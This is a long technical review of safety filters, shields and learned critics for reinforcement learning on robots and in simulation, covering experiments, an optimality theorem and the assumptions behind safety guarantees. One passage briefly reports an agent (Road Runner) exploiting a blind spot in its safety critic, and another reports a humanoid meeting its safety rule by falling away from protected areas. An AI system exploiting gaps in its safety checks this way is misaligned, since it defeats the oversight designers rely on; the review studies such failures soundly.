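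The simulation gap can't explain all of this difference. When Evans and colleagues tested the two methods in the simulator, the supervised agent was again faster, at 31.1 seconds against 32.8, even though the other agent was now driving where it had trained. The agents also learned from different rewards, since the simulator-trained agent earned points for progress and for finishing laps. A fairer test of learning on hardware would train both agents with the same supervisor and reward, one on the car and one in the simulator.

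The approach depends on knowing the track. It would not suit the quadrupeds, because their states have far too many variables for such a grid. Even for the car, letting the speed vary would add another dimension to the grid.

### A filter that adjusts to its own errors

The race car's supervisor always treated its model as accurate. The filter in *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Lu, Gosain and colleagues, 2025) applies reachability analysis to an approximate model of the robot, and it becomes more cautious where the robot's behavior differs from the model's predictions.

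If the full-sized car can brake at only 6 m/s² on one stretch of road but its model uses 8, the car needs 8.3 metres to stop from 10 m/s, rather than the predicted 6.25. A filter that adapts locally can start braking earlier on that stretch and keep its ordinary limits elsewhere. It can do so only once there is evidence of the error, so safety on the first visit depends on the margin the designer allowed.

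Lu and colleagues' filter works with any off-policy learning algorithm. They demonstrated it on a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled research robot, and reported safe learning with minimal human intervention. But a slow wheeled robot can stop almost at once, so there is more time to correct for an error in its model than there would be on a running quadruped.

### How much evidence there is

All five supervisors relied on knowledge that people supplied beforehand. The four described in most detail kept their fallback fixed while the agent learned. The table leaves out the TurtleBot.

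| Robot | Basis of the supervisor | Learning on the robot | Failures without the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 quadruped | Hand-set limits, approximate model | 102 minutes over three tasks | Not counted |
| Go2 quadruped | Hand-set safe region, fallback from a simulator | 60 minutes per run, jump only | Counted, but possibly in a simulator |
| Franka arm | Demonstrations, including failures | 50 episodes in each of three tasks | Counted |
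| F1Tenth car | Track map, vehicle model | About 80 seconds of driving | Not counted on the car |

Only the arm experiment clearly compares learning with and without a supervisor on a physical robot. The lack of other comparisons is partly unavoidable, because training without a supervisor can break the robot. The claim that supervisors reduce failures on hardware therefore relies largely on comparisons made in simulation.

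The runs are also short. The A1 learned its first two gaits in 74 minutes without falling. If falls occur at a constant rate, that result is consistent with a rate as high as one fall every 25 minutes, at 95% confidence. Daneshmand and colleagues averaged their results over four runs, while Li and colleagues do not say how many times they repeated their experiment on the arm.

The settings were also easy, with flat floors, a known track, and a flower as the obstacle. Some recent work on hardware uses no learned supervisor in such settings. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps its robot safe with fixed geometric rules, and the robot replays a successful part of a demonstration when it stops making progress. None of the five studies compares its supervisor with such simple rules on the same robot.

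## Does a supervisor slow learning or lower final performance?

The tests on physical robots mostly counted failures. A supervisor can also change how many steps the agent needs to learn the task and how much reward it earns afterward, and it can affect one of these measures without affecting the others. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone simulations, for example, filtering and safe starts removed almost all violations and reduced the number of steps needed, but hardly changed the final return measured with the filter on.

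A supervised agent may earn less than an unsupervised one for two reasons. If the task rewards dangerous behaviour, any safe agent will earn less. The supervisor may also block safe behaviour, and only this second loss comes from a flaw in the supervisor.

A test in *FAITH* separates slower learning from lower final performance. A point moves along a line with limited acceleration. It has to stay within one unit of the centre, but the reward is highest two units away, so the best safe policy moves to the boundary and stops there. The table compares agents trained with different filters. Three of the filters use a control barrier function, in which a larger α lets the point approach the boundary faster.

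| Filter | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified barrier, α = 3 | −187.5 | 0% |
| Exact barrier | −219.4 | 100% |
| FAITH's learned filter | −220.6 | 100% |
| Simplified barrier, α = 0.5 | −241.4 | 99.95% |

The best possible safe controller also scores −219.4, so the exact filter had almost no effect on final performance. The agent with α = 3 scored 32 points higher, but only by breaking the rule in every episode. The agent with α = 0.5 scored 22 points, or 10%, lower because its filter was stricter than necessary. The simplified barrier ignores the limit on acceleration, so it could be too strict in most places and still allow a few episodes to fail.

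### Why a supervisor might hurt or help

A supervisor lowers performance most directly when it forbids the only fast way to the goal, and more training won't help. It can also keep the agent from collecting the data that would show a forbidden action to be harmless. An agent that keeps pushing against a limit can start chattering, switching rapidly back and forth at the limit instead of making progress. Oh and colleagues cite several earlier papers that treat some loss of performance as a normal consequence of hard safety limits.

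A supervisor can also speed up learning by preventing failures that waste training time. Suppose an untrained robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step, and a fall ends the episode. Only about 5% of episodes will last 300 steps, so the agent rarely practises the later part of the task. If a supervisor prevents the falls, every episode lasts that long.

An unsupervised agent also spends steps in states where its actions can't change the outcome. A car at 80 km/h that has just missed its last chance to brake in time can take up to 28 more steps to reach the curb. Data from those steps can teach the agent which states to avoid, but not how to drive well. A supervised agent doesn't need this data as long as the supervisor stays on.

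### The optimality theorem

Oh and colleagues proved in 2025 that a good enough filter does not lower the reward an agent can eventually reach. The theorem assumes a perfect filter φ, which always executes a safe action and passes safe proposals through unchanged. An action is safe here if every possible next state is still in the safe set, and A_safe(s) is the set of safe actions in state s. With such a filter, three things hold:

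1. The agent never leaves the safe set during training, whatever policies the learning algorithm tries.
2. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment.
3. If a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together are safe, and their return is within ε of what the best safe policy earns in the original environment.

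The third claim holds because the best return in the filtered environment can be neither lower nor higher than that of the best safe policy. A safe policy proposes only safe actions, which the filter leaves unchanged, so its return is the same with the filter as without it. The best return in the filtered environment is therefore at least as high as the best safe policy's. It can't be higher, because any policy combined with the filter executes only safe actions, which makes the combination itself a safe policy.

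The formal proof compares the equations for the best value V of a state. In the filtered environment, the agent may propose anything:

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

In the original environment, it must choose a safe action:

V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones. Both equations therefore maximize over the same set, and because of the discount factor γ, they share a single solution.

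The car seven metres from the curb at 10 metres per second is a small example of this. The task policy can propose five commands, and the filter allows three of them, braking at 2, 4 or 8 m/s². The same three would remain available if the filter replaced acceleration with full braking instead of gentle braking. The theorem holds for any safe replacement, although the choice may affect how quickly the agent learns.

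### What the theorem requires

The filter must protect the largest possible safe set. If it protects a smaller one, the same argument shows only that the agent can reach the best return available inside that set. Every training episode must also start in the safe set, because no filter can keep a car safe if it starts one metre from the curb at 80 km/h. The environment and the filter must stay the same throughout training, so the argument does not cover a supervisor that is still learning.

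The agent has to train with the filter on and keep it afterwards. *FAITH* reports a driving task in which a policy that had adapted to the filter scored 19.2, while one trained without it scored 9.0 once the filter was switched on. Removing the filter after training can do just as much harm, as it did for the simulated point robot that Yang and colleagues trained with a filter and no penalties.

The theorem describes the result of training that has run long enough to converge, not how quickly the agent learns. A filter could meet every condition and still make the agent take ten times as many steps. Oh and colleagues leave the rate of learning to future work. Their second claim also depends on the conditions of existing convergence proofs. For example, the agent must keep trying enough different actions. Those proofs cover methods like Q-learning with a table of values, but generally not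 the large neural networks that robots use.

*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the result to two-player zero-sum games. If both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game restricted to safe policies, meaning that neither player can gain by switching to another safe policy.

### Two driving tasks

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or the surrounding square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall that it must not cross.

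The car's observations consist of 72 numbers in one task and 40 in the other, too many to compute the exact safe set. The researchers therefore used reachability analysis to train a fallback policy and a value function, and built two filters from them. The *value-based* filter switches to the fallback policy when the learned value indicates danger. The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car can stop safely.

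The experiments compared both filters with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations, and with ordinary soft actor-critic, whose episodes ended at the first violation. The filtered agents also learned with soft actor-critic. Each method had five runs, with 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

| Method | Violations in training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
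|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | None | Level with soft actor-critic | Highest |
| Value-based filter | Some, but fewer than either unfiltered method | Level with soft actor-critic | Level with soft actor-critic |
| Soft actor-critic | Most on Circle, second-most on Goal | Level with both filters | Below the rollout-based filter |
| CPO | Most on Goal, second-most on Circle | Much lower, but caught up with more training | Very low, later level with soft actor-critic |

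The agent with the rollout-based filter also learned much faster than the others on Circle, but differed little from them on Goal. Oh and colleagues suggest that the speedup depends on how often seeking reward leads the agent into danger. On Circle, an agent that tries to go faster is more likely to hit the wall, so the filter removes many wasted attempts. On Goal, the shortest path is often clear of obstacles, so the filter has less to remove. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly, for example by moving the walls further from the circle.

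The theorem can't explain the filtered agent's higher return on Circle, because a filter only removes actions and an unfiltered agent could in principle do at least as well. Unfiltered soft actor-critic had stopped improving within the 150,000 steps, so it had probably settled on a worse policy than the filtered agent found.

The filters weren't perfect in the theorem's sense either. The rollout-based filter rejects a safe action if its fallback policy can't bring the car to a stop afterwards. The researchers tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations. The experiments show that an approximate filter can be permissive enough for these tasks, at least when a simulator is available to check each action.

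The step counts exclude training the safety policy, which took two million steps, 20 times the budget for Goal and 13 times that for Circle. For a single task, the filtered agent therefore needed far more experience in total. Engineers can make up for this by reusing the filter for many tasks with the same car and the same obstacles.

### What too much caution costs

A small grid shows how a filter can lower the best attainable return. The agent starts at S and has to reach G. P is a pit, # marks a wall, and the agent can move up, down, left or right.

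```
.  .  .  .  .
S  .  .  .  G
#  #  P  #  #
```

The agent gets 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 1 point for each move, and gets 0 for standing still. Rewards are not discounted, and every move goes in the direction the agent selects.

| States the filter forbids | Best route | Best return |
|---|---|---|
| The pit | Straight ahead, 4 moves | 6 |
| The pit and the cell next to it | Along the top row, 6 moves | 4 |
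| Every cell within two moves of the pit | None | 0 |

All three filters prevent every fall. The first is perfect and blocks only one action, moving down from the cell above the pit. The second blocks the shortcut, so the agent scores two points lower however long it trains. The third closes the whole middle column, so the best policy is to stand still.

The answer changes if the floor is slippery. Suppose an agent leaving the cell above the pit slips and falls into the pit once in a thousand times. That cell is no longer in the safe set, because leaving it always carries some risk. A perfect filter now has to block the shortcut, and the best safe return falls from 6 to 4. A designer who would accept that risk for two extra points needs a filter with a risk threshold. In Srinivasan and colleagues' bridge test, a higher threshold similarly let the agent go straight across.

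Learned filters can become more cautious than intended, so the method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* includes a penalty for forbidding too many actions.

*FAITH* shows how a filter's permissiveness can affect return in a more realistic task. A simulated humanoid robot had to walk at a commanded speed without any part of its body entering areas that stood for people. Without a filter, it did so in 80.4% of episodes. The learned filter raised this to 99.95% and kept 97% of the return. A simpler filter, which treated the robot as a body that can change velocity instantly, reached the same safety rate but kept at most 90% of the return.

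The learned filter lowered the average return more when the researchers pushed the robot at the start of each episode. It raised the share of safe episodes from 21.5% to 85.5%, but the average return fell from 123 to 80. The robot often avoided the protected area by falling away from it, which counted as safe but ended its walk.

### When some risk is acceptable

A risk threshold makes a filter more permissive, but it also removes part of what the theorem depends on. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that once the designer tolerates some probability of failure, in some environments no shield can both keep every policy within that limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged.

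In their counterexample, the agent enters room A or room B with equal probability. In each room, it can choose a safe action or an unsafe one that leads to certain failure. Suppose the designer tolerates an overall failure probability of 0.5. A policy that takes the unsafe action in only one of the rooms is acceptable, whichever room it is, but a policy that takes it in both always fails.

When the agent proposes the fatal action in room A, whether this is acceptable depends on what the policy would have done in room B, which the shield can't observe. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an acceptable policy. If it allows the action, it must block the fatal one in room B, which interferes with another acceptable policy. With a tolerated risk of zero, the shield can block both fatal actions without interfering with any acceptable policy.

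Heck and colleagues therefore settle for a shield that can't allow any additional policy without becoming unsafe. In the example, one such shield permits the fatal action in room A and another permits it in room B. The safety requirement alone doesn't determine which shield is better, because that depends on where the agent earns more reward.

### Shields in MiniGrid

MiniGrid is a popular set of small grid worlds for testing learning agents. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) extended it with slippery floors and moving opponents. Their software translates each grid into a formal model and calculates the risk of every action, which is the probability of eventual failure if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield removes actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. If all actions exceed it, the shield leaves only the least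 risky ones.

In one task, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. The tiles pushed it north or south with a probability of 0.1. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into the lava. The researchers compared shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 against an unshielded agent, averaging five runs of each. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and violated the safety rule only a few times. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

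A stricter threshold keeps the agent further from the lava, yet the researchers report no drop in performance from this. Such a drop would be hard to detect in this task, because there is no penalty per step for taking a longer path. In the grid with the pit, the cautious filter lowered the agent's score because each extra move lost a point.

In the other task, an opponent patrolled the grid, and the agent lost 1 point if caught and 0.01 at every step. The shield was designed to allow no risk, on the assumption that the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent, and its reward stayed low. However, the shield had a complete model of the grid, which the unshielded agent lacked.

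### A shield that has to explore

The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* starts with a list of the states that can follow each action, but not their probabilities. The program counts the outcomes of actions during training, calculates a range for each probability, and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes.

Suppose the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A *robust* shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* one uses the lower figure and allows it. The robust shield seems safer, but if it always blocks the action, the agent never gathers the data that might show the risk to be only 12%.

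The researchers' solution is to let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of training steps and pick at random from all actions, including forbidden ones. When they restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test tasks. The method therefore allows some danger during training to produce a better shield later.

One task, gravity, rewards the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without being dragged in. The table gives the final policy's results, averaged over 100 runs, for shields that look different numbers of steps ahead.

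| Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 99.2% |
| Adaptive, 6 steps | 24.6 | 47.1% |
| Adaptive, 25 steps | 22.2 | 21.5% |
| Adaptive, 50 steps | 19.4 | 13.2% |
| Adaptive, 100 steps | 8.3 | 4.0% |
| Adaptive, 200 steps | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| Built from the true probabilities | 19.9 | 4.5% |

Looking further ahead made the agent safer but reduced its reward. However, the shield built from the true probabilities earned more than twice as much reward as the adaptive shield with 100 steps, at nearly the same level of safety. The adaptive agent earned 22 points less than the unshielded one. About 10 of those points were thus lost because of the safety requirement in this task, and the other 12 because the adaptive shield didn't know the probabilities.

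Caution about unfamiliar actions did not always make the agent safer. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, the robust shield kept the agent on the first tolerable route it found, even though safer routes may have existed. Updating the shield also disrupted learning. In three of the five tasks, reward dropped after an update because the shield suddenly filtered the agent's actions differently, and the agent had to adapt.

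No single interval between shield updates was best. On the gravity task, rebuilding the shield every 2,000 episodes instead of every 250 raised the reward from −2.3 to 12.9, but also raised the share of unsafe episodes from 0% to 8.2%. On a task with sinkholes, the same change lowered the reward from 78.7 to 57.9.

### The studies side by side

The table covers the main studies that measured more than failures. The studies can't be ranked against one another because their tasks and definitions of failure differ, and most counts leave out failures during preparation. Dashes mark missing figures.

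| Study | Prior knowledge | Failures | Learning speed | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues (SQRL) | Easier task in the same simulator | Quadruped: 5%, against about 15% | – | Cube: lower than without the critic |
| Wagener and colleagues (SAILR) | Fallback policy, risk estimates | Orders of magnitude fewer than with cost limits | – | Level with CPO |
| Tseng, pendulum | Practice without a task reward | 3%, against 70% | Faster | Higher |
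| Evans and colleagues, race car | Track map, vehicle model | None | 800 steps, against 30,000 in a simulator | Faster laps |
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | Model of the drone | 0.2% of steps, against 83% | 2.5 times fewer steps, twice the computing time | About equal |
| Yang and colleagues, point robot | Obstacle positions, barrier function | None in training | Rapid | 99% success with filter and penalties, against 51% with neither |
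| Oh and colleagues | Two million steps of safety training | None with the rollout-based filter | Faster on one of two tasks | Equal or higher |
| Wendl and colleagues (SOOPER) | Safe starting policy | Average cost within the limit | – | Best of the methods within the limit, or level with it |
| *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* | Initial data | At least 100 times fewer | Gradual on the cart | Below a method that ignores safety |
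| Li and colleagues (FARL), real arm | Demonstrations, including failures | 73% fewer | Same 50 episodes | No clear difference |
| *FAITH*, walking humanoid | None; filter learned during training | 0.05% of test episodes, against 20% | – | 97% of the unfiltered return |
| Pranger and Könighofer | Complete model of the grid | Few | Faster against the opponent | Higher against the opponent |
| *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gravity | Possible next states | 4% of test episodes, against 99% | Setbacks after updates | 8, against 30 |

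## When does a learned supervisor fail, and what do its guarantees cover?

Failure counts describe runs that have already happened. A guarantee also covers future runs, but only while its assumptions hold. Papers on safety supervisors make four different claims under the name of safety:

| Claim | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never fails | A model of everything the environment can do, and a start inside the safe set | Alshiekh and colleagues' shield |
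| The probability of failure stays below a stated limit | The probabilities of all relevant outcomes, or reliable bounds on them | Heck and colleagues' shields |
| The average cost stays within a budget | A starting policy that meets the budget, and a model with reliable error estimates | SOOPER |
| No guarantee, but few failures observed | Later conditions that match the tests | Recovery RL |

If a failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, a limit on the average cost is also a limit on the probability of failure. The two differ when costs can add up within an episode, because an average cost of 5 may mean 5 in every episode or 500 in one episode out of a hundred. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall (2026) shares Oh and colleagues' objection that cost limits hold only on average, and considers such limits unsuitable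 for highly safety-critical uses.

Limits on the probability of failure are easiest to prove when the model is known. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) proves such a limit for both training and testing, provided the designer knows the dynamics that matter for safety. *ProSh* (2025) works without a model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned backup critic, which is lowest early in training. ProSh's theory also covers only deterministic environments.

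Test results alone support a weaker conclusion. If an agent completes n independent episodes without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 episodes without a failure, and the result doesn't cover a wetter road or a heavier robot than those tested.

### SQRL's four assumptions

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, every policy SQRL tries while learning the new task stays within the risk threshold. They make these assumptions for the analysis but not for their experiments.

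The guarantee assumes that the critic is exact, meaning that it gives the true risk of every state and action the agent has experienced. A neural network only approximates these risks, and even a small error rate can lead to many failures over a long run. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 steps and proposes a dangerous action in 1% of them. If the supervisor misses 2% of those 1,000 proposals and each miss leads to a failure, the agent fails 20 times.

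The number of failures can grow as the agent learns, because the agent collects the reward for dangerous actions that the critic misses but not for those the supervisor blocks. If the missed actions earn high rewards and become five times as common, failures rise from 20 to 100. The supervisor still blocks 980 proposals, so an engineer who watched only the number of interventions would miss the increase. The Road Runner agent found a blind spot of this kind in the corner of the screen.

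**Danger is noticeable just before failure.** Any action that can lead directly into a failure state must do so with a probability above the threshold. Rare accidents break this assumption. On the slippery grid, the agent fell into the pit once in a thousand tries. A perfect critic would put that risk at 0.001, and a supervisor with a threshold of 0.1 would allow the step every time. Over 1,000 such steps, the agent would have a 63% chance of falling at least once. Rare accidents are also hard to learn from, because the agent needs about 3,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

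This approach assumes that the critic's earlier training data include the states and actions that come up in the new task. Learning a new task tends to break this assumption, since the agent must do something it has not done before. Suppose a car's critic was trained only on speeds up to 40 km/h, at which the car needs 7.7 metres to stop. If the network extends the trend in a straight line, it will predict about 15 metres at 80 km/h, but the car needs 31. Srinivasan and colleagues leave such unfamiliar inputs to future work.

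Changes in the environment cause the same problem. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained policies to meet cost limits on simulated diabetes patients, using eight algorithms. The policies often met the limits on those patients but broke safety requirements on new ones, whose bodies responded differently to insulin. A supervisor that predicted blood glucose from each patient's history increased the time spent in the healthy range by 13 to 14% for two of the stronger algorithms.

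That supervisor has no guarantee either, because it makes dangerous recommendations less likely but doesn't rule them out. Kwon and colleagues also switched off its predictions when glucose was between 60 and 80 mg/dL, just above the level that triggers emergency treatment, because small errors in that range had caused repeated, unnecessary corrections.

Even a filter designed for changed conditions performs worse as the change grows. In the navigation tests of *SAFTER* (2026), success fell from 98.8% under a small shift to 88.6% under a medium one and 61.4% under a large one. Removing the reward term that discouraged corrections raised success under the large shift to 76.2%, but lowered it slightly under the small one. Training an agent to avoid interventions can therefore lower its success rate if its surroundings later change. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic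 and Differentiable Action Shields* reports that a mismatch between model and system can make a filter too cautious or cause it to miss imminent failures.

The guarantee assumes that a safe action is always available, meaning that from every state that is not yet a failure, some action can lead to another such state. This is false for almost anything with momentum, such as a car one metre from the curb at 80 km/h. In that situation SQRL executes the least risky action, which may still be very risky. Tseng's pendulum supervisor also sometimes found no action to allow.

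Shields that tolerate some risk can let the agent reach a state where no action meets the safety limit. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* evaluates each state without counting the risks the agent took to get there, so a series of tolerable risks can end in such a state. The shield then permits the safest action and any others whose risk is within a set margin of it.

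### Small risks add up

An exact critic can still mislead if it describes a different policy from the one that is running. SQRL does not update its critic while the agent learns the new task. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0.1 and the critic rates a certain step at 0.05, because the old policy would act cautiously afterwards. A new policy takes ten such steps in a row, each with an independent 5% chance of failure. The supervisor allows all ten, but the probability of failure is

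1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

which is four times the threshold.

A supervisor can prevent this by keeping a running total of the risk. With a limit of 0.1, the first step adds 0.05. The second adds 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, because the agent reaches it only if the first doesn't fail, which brings the total to 0.0975. A third step would raise it to 0.143, so the supervisor rejects that step. SOOPER also keeps a running total, but of costs already incurred. If the only cost is one fatal failure, that total stays at zero until the failure happens, so the supervisor has to add up risks instead.

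A supervisor can also judge a whole sequence of actions at once. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a critic to estimate whether a sequence will finish safely. In simulated navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer than checking single steps, with the same task performance. Such a critic would ideally output 0.40 for the ten risky steps.

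Checking each step separately is enough if the limit on total risk is zero. Heck and colleagues show that once the designer tolerates some risk, the usual thresholds on single steps no longer guarantee a limit on the total, except in two cases. The first is when the critic describes the policy that is running, since its estimate then already includes all later risks. The second is when the risks allowed at each step add up to no more than the total limit. A limit of 0.1 over 1,000 steps then allows an average of 0.0001 per step.

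A running total of risk along one path can also miss risks on other paths. Heck and colleagues give an example with two equally likely rooms and a risk limit of 0.5. Taking the fatal action in either room adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the total, which is within the limit. A shield that assumes safe behaviour in the other room allows the fatal action in both rooms, and an agent that takes it in both always fails. A shield that assumes the worst about the other room is safe, but in tests it permitted the same actions as a shield that allows no risk.

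Their online shield keeps a record of the risky choices it has already allowed. It starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it checks the choices the agent proposed and allows one only if the most dangerous policy then permitted stays within the limit. If the agent first proposes the fatal action in room A, the shield allows it there and blocks it in room B from then on.

In one test, a power-management task, a device had to serve as many requests as possible before its battery ran out. The agent optimized only for reward, and the limit on the probability of failure was 0.01.

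| Shield | Probability of failure | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.479 | 100% |
| Threshold on each step | 0.479 | 100% |
| No risk tolerated | 0 | 77.1% |
| Online shield | 0.010 | 79.0% |

The per-step threshold had no effect here. In a drone delivery task with the same limit, it kept the risk at 0.001, so its effect depends on the task. The online shield met the limit but allowed only slightly more actions than the shield that tolerated no risk. The online shield also needs a complete model of the environment, and on some tasks it used several hundred megabytes of memory, while the simpler shields used only a few.

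### Overestimating risk on purpose

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* deals with the inexact critic by making its errors fall on the side of caution. Training adds this term to the critic's usual loss:

α · (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the policy's present actions)

Reducing this term lowers the estimated risk of recorded actions and raises the estimated risk of actions the policy now tends to take. These effects cancel where the policy still behaves as it did in the data, so the estimates rise only where it has begun to do something new. The weight α controls how much they rise.

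The risk threshold changes after every round of training:

ε = (1 − γ) · (χ − failure rate in the last round)

where χ is the failure rate that the designer tolerates. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. More failures make it stricter. The supervisor draws up to 100 actions from the policy and executes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none passes. Choosing the lowest of many estimates tends to favour actions whose risk the critic underestimates, which works against the deliberate caution.

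The method also keeps each new policy close to the last one. This allows a proof that, with high probability, the new policy's chance of failure is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the error from measuring the failure rate on a limited sample, Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates risk, and δ limits how far the policy may change. ε_C is the largest average change in risk that the new policy causes in any state.

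This bound is often too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times ε_C. A change in risk of just 0.001 makes that term 1.4, and a bound above 1 doesn't restrict a probability. The critic would have to overestimate risk by 0.014 to cancel the term.

The experiments support the method better than the bound does. They covered five simulated tasks, including a car avoiding traps, a robot arm pushing a block without toppling it, and a quadruped learning to walk. The cautious critic reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better reward. Lower values of χ led to fewer failures but slower learning. Even with χ = 0, the agent failed quite often at first because the critic had not yet learned to recognize failure. The failure rate dropped after about 500 episodes.

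Caution reduces reward more when the critic cannot distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares filters that work on compressed descriptions of the robot's observations. In a description learned without safety labels, almost every safe step shared a category with a dangerous one. A separate description trained only on the labels kept more safe steps apart from dangerous ones. When the researchers adjusted the filters to miss the same share of dangers, the filter with the separate description refused about half as many safe actions. A better description can therefore recover some of the lost reward without increasing risk.

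### Checking for a way back

Goodall's method accepts an action only if a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. It learns the system's behaviour with Gaussian processes, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did. Before each action, it predicts the states that would follow from that action and then N steps of the backup controller. Each prediction is a region that should contain the true state with a chosen probability. The action passes if all the regions lie within the safety limits and the last one lies where the backup controller can keep the system indefinitely.

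Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, nine metres from the curb, and the data show only that it can brake at between 6 and 8 m/s². If it coasts for a tenth of a second, it will have eight metres left but may need 8.3 to stop, so the shield brakes instead. After further data narrow the range to between 7 and 8 m/s², the car needs at most 7.1 metres to stop, so the shield lets it coast.

The total risk over a run is at most the sum of the risks allowed at each step. The proof assumes that the system behaves smoothly, that the Gaussian processes' error estimates are reliable, and that the predicted states are close enough to normally distributed. The designer must also supply the backup controller and a region where it works under every expected disturbance. This takes considerable knowledge of a system whose dynamics the method otherwise treats as unknown.

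Goodall tested the method on ten simulated tasks, with five runs of each. Some violations occurred early in training, before the error estimates had become reliable, but by the end the method prevented every violation on all ten tasks. The loss of reward varied by task. When a cart had to move at a target speed while balancing a pole, the shielded agent scored 30.7, while constrained policy optimisation scored 152 and was safe in 98% of cases. According to Goodall, the shielded agent had the best reward among the methods that were always safe on seven of the ten tasks.

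The hardest task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables. The shield prevented every fall, but only by overriding the learned policy at every step. The robot scored 1,000 points, the full bonus for staying upright over 1,000 steps. Goodall attributes this to the backup controller and the small region in which its safety could be verified. Finding larger verified regions for robots that make and break contact with the ground remains an open problem.

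### Allowing for unknown probabilities

A shield can also account for limited data by using a range for each probability. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) sample every action in every state and calculate how high or low each outcome's true probability could be. The shield then assumes the worst values within these ranges. If an action has caused no failure in ten tries, a standard 95% interval still allows a failure probability of up to 31%. After 1,000 tries without a failure, the upper end is 0.4%, and after 20,000 it is 0.02%. The shield's ranges have to be wider than these, because all of them must be correct at once.

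The agent carries a risk budget from one step to the next and decides how to divide it among the possible outcomes. In the example with two rooms, an agent with a budget of 0.5 must divide it before it knows which room it will enter. The average across the rooms can be at most 0.5, so the agent can assign 1 to room A and 0 to room B, or 0.5 to each. A budget of 1 permits the fatal action, and a budget of 0.5 permits it half the time. This avoids Heck and colleagues' impossibility result because the shield no longer needs information about what the agent would have done in the other room. Under mild assumptions, the shield allows exactly the policies that are safe for all probabilities in the ranges.

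The guarantee holds with a stated confidence, which was 95% in the experiments. If the limit on failure is 1%, there is still a 5% chance that the ranges are wrong and the limit does not apply, so the overall probability of failure is about 6% in the worst case.

The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and *Pacman*, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. With few samples, the probability ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the safety limit, and in other cases the shield was safe but the agent earned little reward. With many samples, the agent earned almost as much as it did with a shield built from the true probabilities. Agents often earned more with a shield that used the most likely value of each probability instead of a range, but they frequently broke the safety limit when data were limited.

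Each measurement of safety used only 15 episodes, averaged over three runs. Fifteen episodes without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 18%, so confidence in a strict limit has to come from the proof. Sampling is the larger obstacle for a physical robot, because someone has to try each action many times in each state, including the dangerous ones. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did this in a simulator, and the guarantee holds for a real robot only if the simulator has the same probabilities.

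### Dangers that leave no trace in the data

None of these methods protects against a failure that nobody has defined. If the records label an event harmless, the critic learns that it is harmless, however much data it has. Similarly, the humanoid's falls in *FAITH* counted as safe because the rule covered only the protected areas.

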